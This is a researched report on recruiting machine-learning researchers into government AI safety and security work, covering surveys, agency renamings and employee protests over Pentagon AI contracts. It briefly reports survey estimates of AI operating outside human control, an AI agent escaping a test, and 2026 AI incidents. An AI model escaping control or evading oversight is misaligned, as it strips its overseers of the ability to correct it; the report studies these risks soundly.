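Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, paid about 28 randomly selected authors from three leading machine-learning conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. This was their overall order of preference:

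1. Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI*, on how larger systems come to behave in new ways.
2. A talk by Gates on what AI researchers had said in the interviews.
3. Sam Bowman's case for language researchers to engage with safety.
4. John Schulman's answers to frequent arguments about alignment.
5. Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*.
6. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research.
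7. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern methods.
8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from AI that seeks power.

Gates and Burns concluded that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material written by and for people like themselves. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. The last two readings on the list were popular among people already committed to AI safety, so advocates who send researchers their own favourites may be choosing badly.

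The ranking doesn't show why participants liked some pieces more than others. They could see who had written each piece, and a claim may seem less speculative when it comes from a respected colleague. But authorship doesn't explain everything, since Gates came second without being a machine-learning researcher and Christiano, who is one, came sixth. The pieces also differed in topic, format and length, and everyone received them in the same order. The top two average scores for liking were 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few readers.

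Researchers can also like a text without changing their minds. Commenters on the pilot survey by Gates and Burns pointed out that Steinhardt's posts hardly mention existential risk. A researcher could enjoy the posts, agree with them completely and carry on as before. One commenter suggested asking how much each piece had changed the reader's mind, which the survey had not done.

Field did try to measure changes of mind. Each participant rated the nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages and rated the statements again. The passages were Russell's piece, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and a news article about preventing AI misuse that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Readers found Russell's argument the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out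 chance, and the passages did not differ significantly in their effects.

Field suggests that people hold firm worldviews that a short text won't shift. That may be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, a comparison of final ratings would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it were about one point on the five-point scale. Using each person's earlier ratings helps, but the experiment could still have missed a modest and useful effect.

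Recruiters can make a reasonable first guess from the two studies together, though neither tested it. Researchers will probably be more receptive to a tester who describes a fault found in a real model than to an official who warns about the fate of humanity or the nation.

### From worry to work

Believing that a risk is serious, wanting more research on it and being ready to do that research are different things. Most of Field's respondents thought researchers should be concerned, and in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, a strong majority wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Both results concern what the field ought to do, and researchers can hold these views without being willing to work on safety themselves.

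Gates also asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested and three already did such work. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, find a specific research question or have some incentive. Those who were not interested had other skills and priorities, felt it was not their problem, or wanted to see examples in current systems.

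Researchers who accepted the first argument were about as likely to be interested in alignment work, or already doing it, as those who did not. Among the people with a usable answer to both questions, the figures were 12 of 37 and 4 of 13, or about 3 in 10 in each group. The comparison is shaky because Gates tended not to ask sceptics about alignment work, so the 13 may have been unusually open to it. Even so, it does not support the idea that convincing researchers of the argument recruits them to alignment work.

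Five or six months later, Gates asked interviewees what effect the conversation had had. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said it had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it led them to do something new at work. None of those 12 were among the 13 who had said they were potentially interested in alignment research. The numbers are small, and "something new" could mean much less than a career change, but the result is a reason not to treat people who express interest as likely hires.

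For people who are already interested, a well-defined project and paid time to learn may therefore matter more than another argument about danger. AE Studio's offer of a team of engineers for two weeks meets that need more directly than either framing does.

Persuading researchers that AI is dangerous can also turn them against a national project. In the Cybernews poll, almost 40 per cent of respondents wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently covers the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. If a recruiter convinces such people that superintelligence is near and dangerous, they may have more reason to want a halt. They might agree to test models but refuse to help build them.

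### A test of the two framings

None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to a national-security or a civilisational version of the same appeal. Field came closest, but Aschenbrenner argues in his series from both the free world's interests and humanity's, and Field measured belief rather than interest in a job. For CSET's foreign-threat item, people predicted their own reactions.

A government team with a real vacancy could run a better test. It would compile a list of eligible people with relevant skills and email each one of three advertisements, chosen at random. One would use the national-security framing, another the civilisational framing, and the third would describe only the job. The employer, duties, salary, clearance requirements and publication rules would be the same in all three, and every statement would have to be true.

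The team would count how many people in each group opened the application form, applied, and accepted an offer. The results would include everyone who received an email, even those who deleted it, so people who didn't respond would not be a source of bias. This is a large advantage over a questionnaire.

This comparison is difficult because it needs so many people. If one version led 10 per cent of recipients to open the form and another led 15 per cent, the team would need about 680 people per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the team counted completed applications instead, and the rates were 1 and 1.5 per cent, it would need about 7,750 people per version, or more than 23,000 for all three. A single team would probably have to count opened forms, or pool its results with other teams over several rounds of hiring.

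The test should also look at who responds, because a patriotic advertisement might bring in more applicants overall but lose the few specialists the team most wants, especially those born abroad. Briefly asking recipients what they thought the job involved would help explain any difference. The DOD would need to run its own test, because a framing that works for a civilian agency could fail when the Pentagon uses it.

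## How researchers and security officials describe the same work

A researcher who measures how well a model can break into a computer network might call the work a safety evaluation. An official reading the results might call it a threat assessment, or a check on whether the army can use the model. Sometimes they differ only in vocabulary, but they can also want different things from the work. Officials' own opinions can also differ greatly from the language their institutions use.

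### Two cultures on paper

People often blame the Pentagon's trouble in attracting AI specialists on a clash of cultures. Voss and Ryseff looked for evidence of such a clash in a RAND report, *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* (2022). They compared official documents in which the DOD and Silicon Valley software companies state the values they want their people to hold, and matched the language to five types of organisational culture.

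| Culture type | What it values, in plain terms | DOD compared with Silicon Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of Duty | Service and obligation | Furthest apart |
| Hierarchy | Rank, rules and set procedures | Far apart; the DOD is much more hierarchical |
| Adhocracy | Experiment and quick adaptation | Notably similar |
| Market | Competition and results | Small gap; Silicon Valley emphasises it more |
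| Clan | Loyalty and teamwork | Closest |

The gap on duty is most relevant to the national-security framing, which appeals to duty. "Your country needs your skill" is familiar language at the Pentagon and probably rare in a software company's handbook. But a handbook is weak evidence of what employees feel, and service to the country was a common answer when CSET asked AI professionals for the best reason to take DOD work. Frontier AI companies may also differ from the software industry as a whole. OpenAI declares in its 2018 charter that its primary duty is to humanity, so its staff are used to talk of duty, though to humanity rather than to a country.

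The similarity on adhocracy may partly reflect what DOD leaders want, since they hope for a more innovative and agile culture and set out their goals in official documents. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, asked national-security practitioners what would hold back military use of AI. One blamed "a culture that confuses caution with control", and about a quarter of the answers mentioned slow, outdated procurement. Voss and Ryseff advise the DOD to find the units that already like to experiment and put suitable people there. A researcher considering a defence job could likewise ask about the culture of the unit before that of the whole department.

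### Is it basic research?

University researchers can take defence money without joining the hierarchy. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman argue in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) that the safe distance many of these researchers see between basic research and war is largely an illusion. They started with 46,175 calls for research proposals issued on a US government website between 2007 and 2023, narrowed these to 9,292 from the DOD, and kept the 7,187 documents in PDF format.

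They built a searchable database and grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, usually the year, to follow programmes over time. They also used a topic model, which sorts passages by the words that tend to occur together. These tools helped them choose which documents to read closely, and they drew their conclusions from that reading.

Widder and colleagues think that military agencies steer researchers' questions and that researchers' promises shape what the agencies ask for, a process they call "enlistment". Funding calls from 2017 and 2018, for example, cited the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and several barred applicants from using it. From about 2020, the calls increasingly treated AI as inevitable. They still listed its faults, but as reasons to fund more research.

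Widder and colleagues mainly criticise the label "basic research". They argue that it gives academics "moral wiggle room", because they can think of their work as unconnected with war while they tailor their proposals to the needs of the armed forces. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "blue sky" research and quotes the DOD's definition of basic research, which is study that aims at greater knowledge with no specific application or product in mind. But it also requires the work to relate to "long-term national security needs" and lists training students for the defence workforce among its aims. An Army call for basic research on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, mentions artillery targeting as a possible use.

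There is a good case that the label is still accurate. The DOD defines basic research by its aim, so a funder can hope for practical benefits without making the research applied. A health agency that funds work on how cells divide hopes for cancer treatments, but the work is still basic. Much of the research is also public. Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the DOD, makes freedom to publish the default, so a hospital or a foreign army can read the results. Some projects would suit a civilian funder equally well. In 2019, for example, DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly issued a call for machine-learning systems that learn from a continuous stream of data.

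The study also can't show how common the problem is. Widder and colleagues examined calls, which describe what an agency hopes to fund, but not the grants that followed. They describe their analysis as indicative and don't count how many basic-research calls mention the battlefield. Some of their most warlike examples, such as an Air Force call on automatic target recognition, openly invite military work, so the agency isn't using the word "basic" to hide a military purpose. They also interviewed no grant holders, so it is a guess that the label eases anyone's conscience. CSET's survey gives this some support, since most respondents said they would be more willing to do DOD work if the money were only for basic research, though they may have been thinking of their freedom to publish.

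Research that the DOD calls "basic" usually is basic, but academics can't reliably tell from the label why the DOD wants it. To learn the purpose, they have to read the rest of the call for proposals, especially how the agency will rank proposals and what it will fund next. For example, one basic-research programme, on an "Internet of Battlefield Things", included a path to funding for applied work.

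The purpose of safety research can be hard to separate from its result. In May 2022 DARPA asked for ways to make autonomous systems trustworthy, and described trust as "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy". The call listed faster missions among the benefits. A researcher could describe the same project as getting AI systems to behave predictably, and both descriptions would be true. The difference between them would matter only when the research was finished and someone had to decide how much more autonomy to allow.

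### What security practitioners fear

Judging by DARPA's calls, security officials want more autonomy and more speed, but many of the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues were much warier. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran the survey, sending 350 invitations through professional contacts and their referrals and receiving 111 completed responses. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents were current or former US government staff, with a median of ten years' service, and almost half of those staff had worked for the DOD.

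| Question | Result |
|---|---:|
| Put adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among the top three AI threats to the US | 72% |
| Put humans gradually ceding agency to AI among the top three | 39% |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years (median) | 33% |
| Gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% |
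| Expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the US and China | 54% |
| Wanted the US to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons | 61% |

The estimate for loss of control looks startling next to the others. Respondents disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. "Outside human control" could cover anything from an AI agent escaping a test for an hour to a permanent takeover. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent, so many must have expected that humanity could survive a loss of control. The researchers' median in the latest AI Impacts survey was much higher, at 10 per cent, but that question also covered permanent disempowerment, so researchers aren't necessarily more worried.

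The practitioners answered the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. OpenAI published its account of the break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that respondents were engaging with "some of the most serious AI incidents to date", but the incidents they describe became public after the survey closed or too late to explain its results. If anything, the incidents have probably made practitioners more worried since.

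IST's report overstates its most striking result in two places. Its survey asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI leadership, and how high the actual risk is. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, and 61 per cent of them put the actual risk at or above their own limit. About 25 put it in a higher range than their limit, 9 in the same range and 22 in a lower one. The report wrongly claims that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their limit, when only about 45 per cent of the 56 put it in a higher range. The foreword attributes the 61 per cent result to "a majority of respondents", although those 34 people are less than a third of the sample.

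Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven when Google's employees protested against it, wrote the foreword with Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive. They now advise AI companies to put resources into testing instead of racing to build more capable models. They also write that the sample size was meant to keep the survey from being "overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample doesn't remove non-response bias. Eighty-five per cent of respondents worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs, so they are a poor guide to what the average security official thinks. Since IST also counted former officials, they may be a poor guide to the current government's views too.

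The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was IST's partner in the wider project. It campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and it published enough detail for readers to check the 61 per cent figure. The sponsor may still have influenced which subjects the survey covered and who wanted to take part.

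Not all respondents were alarmed. One complained that leaders had held back innovation by focusing too much on risk. On the trade-off between speed and safety, 38 per cent wanted a balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed. IST describes this as slightly skewed towards caution, but about three more people leaned towards safety than towards speed.

American leadership mattered to them but did not dominate their answers. When they ranked their concerns about military AI, decisions made too fast for human commanders came first, weapons that kill without human authorisation second, and adversaries eroding US technological superiority third. Only 10 per cent would prioritise developing AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build.

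Recruiters could appeal to a fear of misuse that both groups share. Practitioners ranked misuse as the top threat, and malicious use was one of the more common worries among researchers in the UCL survey, who rarely named geopolitics. The practitioners also wanted help that safety researchers can provide. Several complained that the government could not check companies' claims independently, and about three-quarters rated model testing as effective against catastrophic risk (the report gives both 74 and 79 per cent). Several preferred sharing information with companies to a "Manhattan Project" model, which they feared would make the government more dependent on a few firms.

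### From "safety" to "security"

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quoted him as saying that the institute's work "won't change". It also announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The release said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

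Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start. He and Kyle were partly right, because the institute continued to test models for chemical, biological and cyber risks. But its remit had become narrower than its 2023 aim, leaving less room for research on biased algorithms.

The press release named dangers that come from people, such as attackers and fraudsters, but left out AI systems that act against their developers' intent. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore them. He also said his department would deal with bias through other programmes. Judging by the letter that Burnham later cited to Parliament, the institute continued to consider loss of control.

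The AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to another part of the change, the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the group took this as a sign that the government was turning to "frontier AI use within the defense and national security apparatus". Kyle described the partnership as a way to assess what advanced AI can do in science that could have civilian or military uses. Assessing a model is different from deploying it, but an assessment also shows a defence laboratory what the model might be useful for.

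In the United States, the name change came with more hostility to the old name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, called the new CAISI "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security", as quoted in FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. He also promised that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, found this language somewhat contradictory. The language would also be awkward for a recruiter, because Lutnick treated national security first as a pretext and then as the centre's purpose.

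FedScoop judged that the centre would keep more or less the same main role of evaluating models, making voluntary agreements with companies and writing security guidance. The emphasis moved to foreign influence through adversaries' AI and, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those examples did not include loss of control. In 2025 an official could have said that nobody had demonstrated this risk outside a laboratory, but that is much harder to say after the incidents of summer 2026.

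Commentators disagreed about how much had changed:

- Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that the old institute was supposed to work with academics and civil society, while the new one was "industry's primary point of contact". She traced the shift back to the Biden administration. At the first workshop for the institute, in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became a group on safety and security.
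- Carvao, in a second article, saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.
- MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published the advocacy group ARI's view that the core mission would continue under a new name.

They disagree partly because they care about different tasks. Someone who mainly wants the government to test models would see continuity, while someone who wants it to listen to the public would see a loss. All three write about policy, so their comments are not evidence of how potential applicants for testing jobs reacted.

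A third name lost the word "safety" in May 2026, when NIST's AI Safety Consortium, with about 280 members, became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that one of the consortium's six new task groups covers the "bias and limitations" of generative AI. The American body therefore kept bias as a subject, while the British institute had ruled it out as a focus, a difference that isn't apparent from their names.

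### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", except in laws and existing documents. The full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, praises the technology's "promise" and "limitless opportunities" and does not mention its dangers. Trump explained the change by saying, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

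The executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" changed no agency's remit, and it kept the existing legal definition while officials drafted a new one. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the existing definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. This would presumably include spam filters. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned of confusion with what researchers mean by superintelligence. For instance, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, but the government now also uses that name for its everyday software.

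Government scientists have to use the new term in public. NASA's instructions cover presentations and media interviews, according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. A NASA scientist explaining how a Mars rover steers itself would therefore have to call the technology "super intelligence". A researcher used to precise terms might just find this silly, or might wonder what else their employer would want reworded.

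The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's programmes continued unchanged and that, according to Marine Corps guidance, the new name does not affect the rules on responsible use. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, said the office's mission was to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain".

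The government also set up a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). His group has 120 days to examine AI's risks and opportunities. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. But 87 per cent of IST's practitioners saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years. Researchers who know only the official language could easily underestimate how many people in national security share their worries.

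The new vocabulary also makes job adverts harder to understand. Applicants for a post in "super intelligence safety" would have to read the list of duties to find out whether the job involves testing a chatbot that answers questions about passports or working out how to control a machine far more intelligent than its operators.

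## What AI company employees have signed, refused and resigned over

Since 2018, employees of Google and OpenAI have signed letters, backed a lawsuit and resigned over defence contracts. These disputes were about what an employer sold to the armed forces, not whether anyone would join a government safety team.

### Project Maven and the pledge that followed

By early April 2018, more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to withdraw from Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote, according to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. They also wanted a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". The total later passed 4,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees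 oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

The employees refused a whole category of work. They wrote that helping with military surveillance "and potentially lethal outcomes" was unacceptable (Common Dreams, 2018). A ban on "warfare technology" would presumably also rule out missile defence. Frontier safety work is harder to classify. Checking whether a commercial chatbot helps people make nerve agents has little to do with war, but checking a targeting system before the army uses it might count as helping to build it.

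A Google spokesman replied that most employees had signed before the company could explain the project, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Some may have known little about Maven. But the number of signatures kept rising, and about a dozen employees resigned, as Fortune (2018) reported, citing the technology site Gizmodo. That is roughly one resignation for every 330 signatures.

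Google decided not to renew the contract, a decision that most of the conference authors surveyed in 2019 supported. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The protesters had won even though the 3,100 people who signed their letter were "not quite 5%" of the workforce, according to Newser's *3K Google Workers Sign Letter to CEO Over Pentagon Work* (2018). Maven was a pilot programme that Google could give up with little loss, which probably helped the protesters.

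Their victory did not last. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone-footage work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). TIME reported that in 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, which they thought broke the company's own rules. In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from those rules.

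Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned that June, writes that Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on a promise that its AI would never serve military purposes. Turner adds that Hassabis later told staff the principles "haven't changed". A researcher who has watched a company withdraw a written pledge after less than seven years has good reason to ask what would stop a national project from doing the same.

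### The two uses that Anthropic refused

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its existing contract's bans on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 27 February to comply. Anthropic kept the bans, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day. On 3 March Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Until then the government had applied the label "supply-chain risk" only to foreign companies.

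Before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI had begun to sign an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Two days later there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to a blog post, Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). This is a weak source, but its figures fit the earlier and later press counts. By 10 March the total was nearly 900, and it later approached 1,000.

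The signatories asked their leaders to keep refusing the department's "current demands" for permission to use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Their request did not cover other defence work, such as logistics, missile defence and protecting military networks. An engineer could consistently sign the letter and join a CAISI testing team.

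The letter also gave people solidarity as a reason to sign. It accused the government of using fear to divide the companies, and Reece (2026), in *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*, quotes its stated purpose as "shared understanding and solidarity". An employee who did not object to autonomous weapons might have signed because the government was threatening a competitor, while a pacifist who wanted a stronger letter might have signed because none was circulating that week.

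At least one OpenAI employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the company's deal. Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, was concerned about nearly the same two uses, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that he shared Anthropic's limits. After employees objected and customers boycotted ChatGPT, he apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

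### An appeal to the national interest, against the Pentagon

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting it. They included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. According to Nolan, they warned that punishing the company would damage "the United States' industrial and scientific competitiveness".

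This argument is about losing a technological lead, so it belongs to the national-security framing, and the employees used it against the DOD. Some researchers at leading companies are evidently willing to argue in those terms, but it is unclear how far they believe the argument. Turner, who signed the brief, recalls that the non-profit Protect Democracy put it together, and a lawyer addressing an American court would naturally stress American interests.

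Two courts have since ruled differently on the two designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, because the second law does not require a supplier to have hostile intentions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Adevărul, 2026, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*), and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

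Two days later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits would be much broader than the two Anthropic defended in public, and broader than anything the signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" asked for.

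Safety researchers may find the appeals court's reasoning more troubling than Michael's remarks. The majority accepted that the way Anthropic trained its model could constrain military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The department feared, as a commander reasonably would, that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. But safety researchers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the government had persuaded a court to treat a tendency to refuse as a security risk. A researcher considering a DOD post would want to know which requests the department still wanted models to refuse.

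### Google signs anyway

In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract says that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google must also adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

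When news of the likely deal leaked, about 600 employees signed a letter to Pichai opposing it, including some 20 directors and vice-presidents who gave their names. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, they asked him to "reject any classified workloads" because they saw no other way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with serious harm.

This demand is broader in one respect than the two limits in "We Will Not Be Divided". Read literally, it would stop Google from helping with a classified test of whether a model could shut down the power grid. The employees were presumably more concerned about secrecy than testing, since staff cannot check how a customer uses a model on a network they cannot see. They objected to their company's contracts, so their demand does not rule out joining a government team with its own access to classified results, but it does show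 how much the loss of outside scrutiny worried them.

Google replied in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. An unnamed DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan estimated that the letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures. Former and current employees told Nolan why staff have less influence than in 2018. After Maven, the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs have made people more cautious, and executives hope that AI will replace some engineers. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so Google could say it was only following the industry.

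Most of these explanations come from people who opposed the contract, and a single defeat is weak evidence. The designation of Anthropic may explain the outcome just as well. Google risked losing a customer when it refused in 2018, but by 2026 it had seen the government try to shut a company out of the whole defence supply chain after it refused. If that decided the matter, even 4,000 signatures might have failed.

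Staff still seem to have some influence. In March, according to a *New York Times* report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because of the Maven protests eight years earlier, in 2018, and the employees' court brief added to their doubts. Google also dropped a bid for a drone contract, which Turner takes as evidence that its ethics review sometimes works.

Turner himself did not think that numbers mattered much. He guessed that Google would shrug if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but would listen if about ten people it could not replace were ready to leave, or perhaps only Dean. In February he and some friends collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division for a petition asking Dean to fight for limits. He then wrote a 25-page proposal for Dean to put to Pichai:

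- Google would refuse autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people.
- It would accept uses such as missile defence.
- A seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist, would advise on contracts and could delay them by no more than ten days.
- If executives overrode the body's advice, a yearly report would tell the AI staff.

Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, but Turner never received their assessment. Dean stayed at Google when it signed the Pentagon deal, although he, Hassabis and DeepMind had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that building the best AI for a military that wants such weapons amounts to supporting them. One reply is that permitting a use is different from building a weapon, and IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* notes that nobody has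 shown that Google's models select targets independently. Because the contract is classified, a signatory of the pledge could hardly find out whether they do. Dean left Google in August, and Turner acknowledges that no public evidence connects his departure to the deal.

Some employees have tried union organizing, a more durable form of pressure. In May 2026, DeepMind workers in Britain began a campaign for what would be the first union at a frontier AI laboratory, according to Fortune (2026).

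### Why people left

The people who resigned from Google over the contract had much more varied reasons than the headlines suggest. Those reasons matter to a recruiter because only some of them could be addressed.

Turner's proposal shows he would have accepted a contract with firm limits, even one that covered some weapons. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in October, also objected to the conditions. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough to deploy AI "safely and responsibly" in military and classified settings (Dennis, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI*). He considered current models "not robust enough" for such uses (Mint, *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*). Someone with Kirsch's objections might see a reason to join a government testing team if that team could delay a deployment.

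Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind later that month, would be much harder to win over. Her work, on routing electricity through power grids, had little to do with weapons. She objected to Google's contracts with both the American and Israeli armed forces, and wrote to colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would "definitely be a net evil", according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Better testing would not address those objections. She later said that staff should have gone on strike instead of relying on petitions, according to HR NEWS, in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

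René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, feared that the Pentagon would use Google's AI for mass surveillance of Europeans, "directly against me and mine", according to Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Anthropic defended a limit on *domestic* surveillance, which protects people in the United States, and hundreds of employees asked their own companies to adopt the same limit. Many researchers at American companies were born elsewhere, and Liguori is an Italian living in London. Such people have little to gain from an appeal to defend America, and even less from a promise not to spy on Americans.

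Money also affects who resigns. Mayrhofer said that he did not blame colleagues who stayed, because he had a tenured university post and did not depend on his Google salary. Cameron Chell, who runs a drone company, told Dennis that Google's pay left the protesters free to take whatever position they wanted. He meant this as a criticism, but it also implies that threats to resign are credible, and that people with large savings can refuse a government as easily as they can leave a company.

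Other researchers have resigned because they thought their employers were careless about the dangers of the technology itself. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about those dangers. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and moved to Anthropic. He wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Biddle describes another wave of departures in 2026 by people who feared that AI might turn against humanity.

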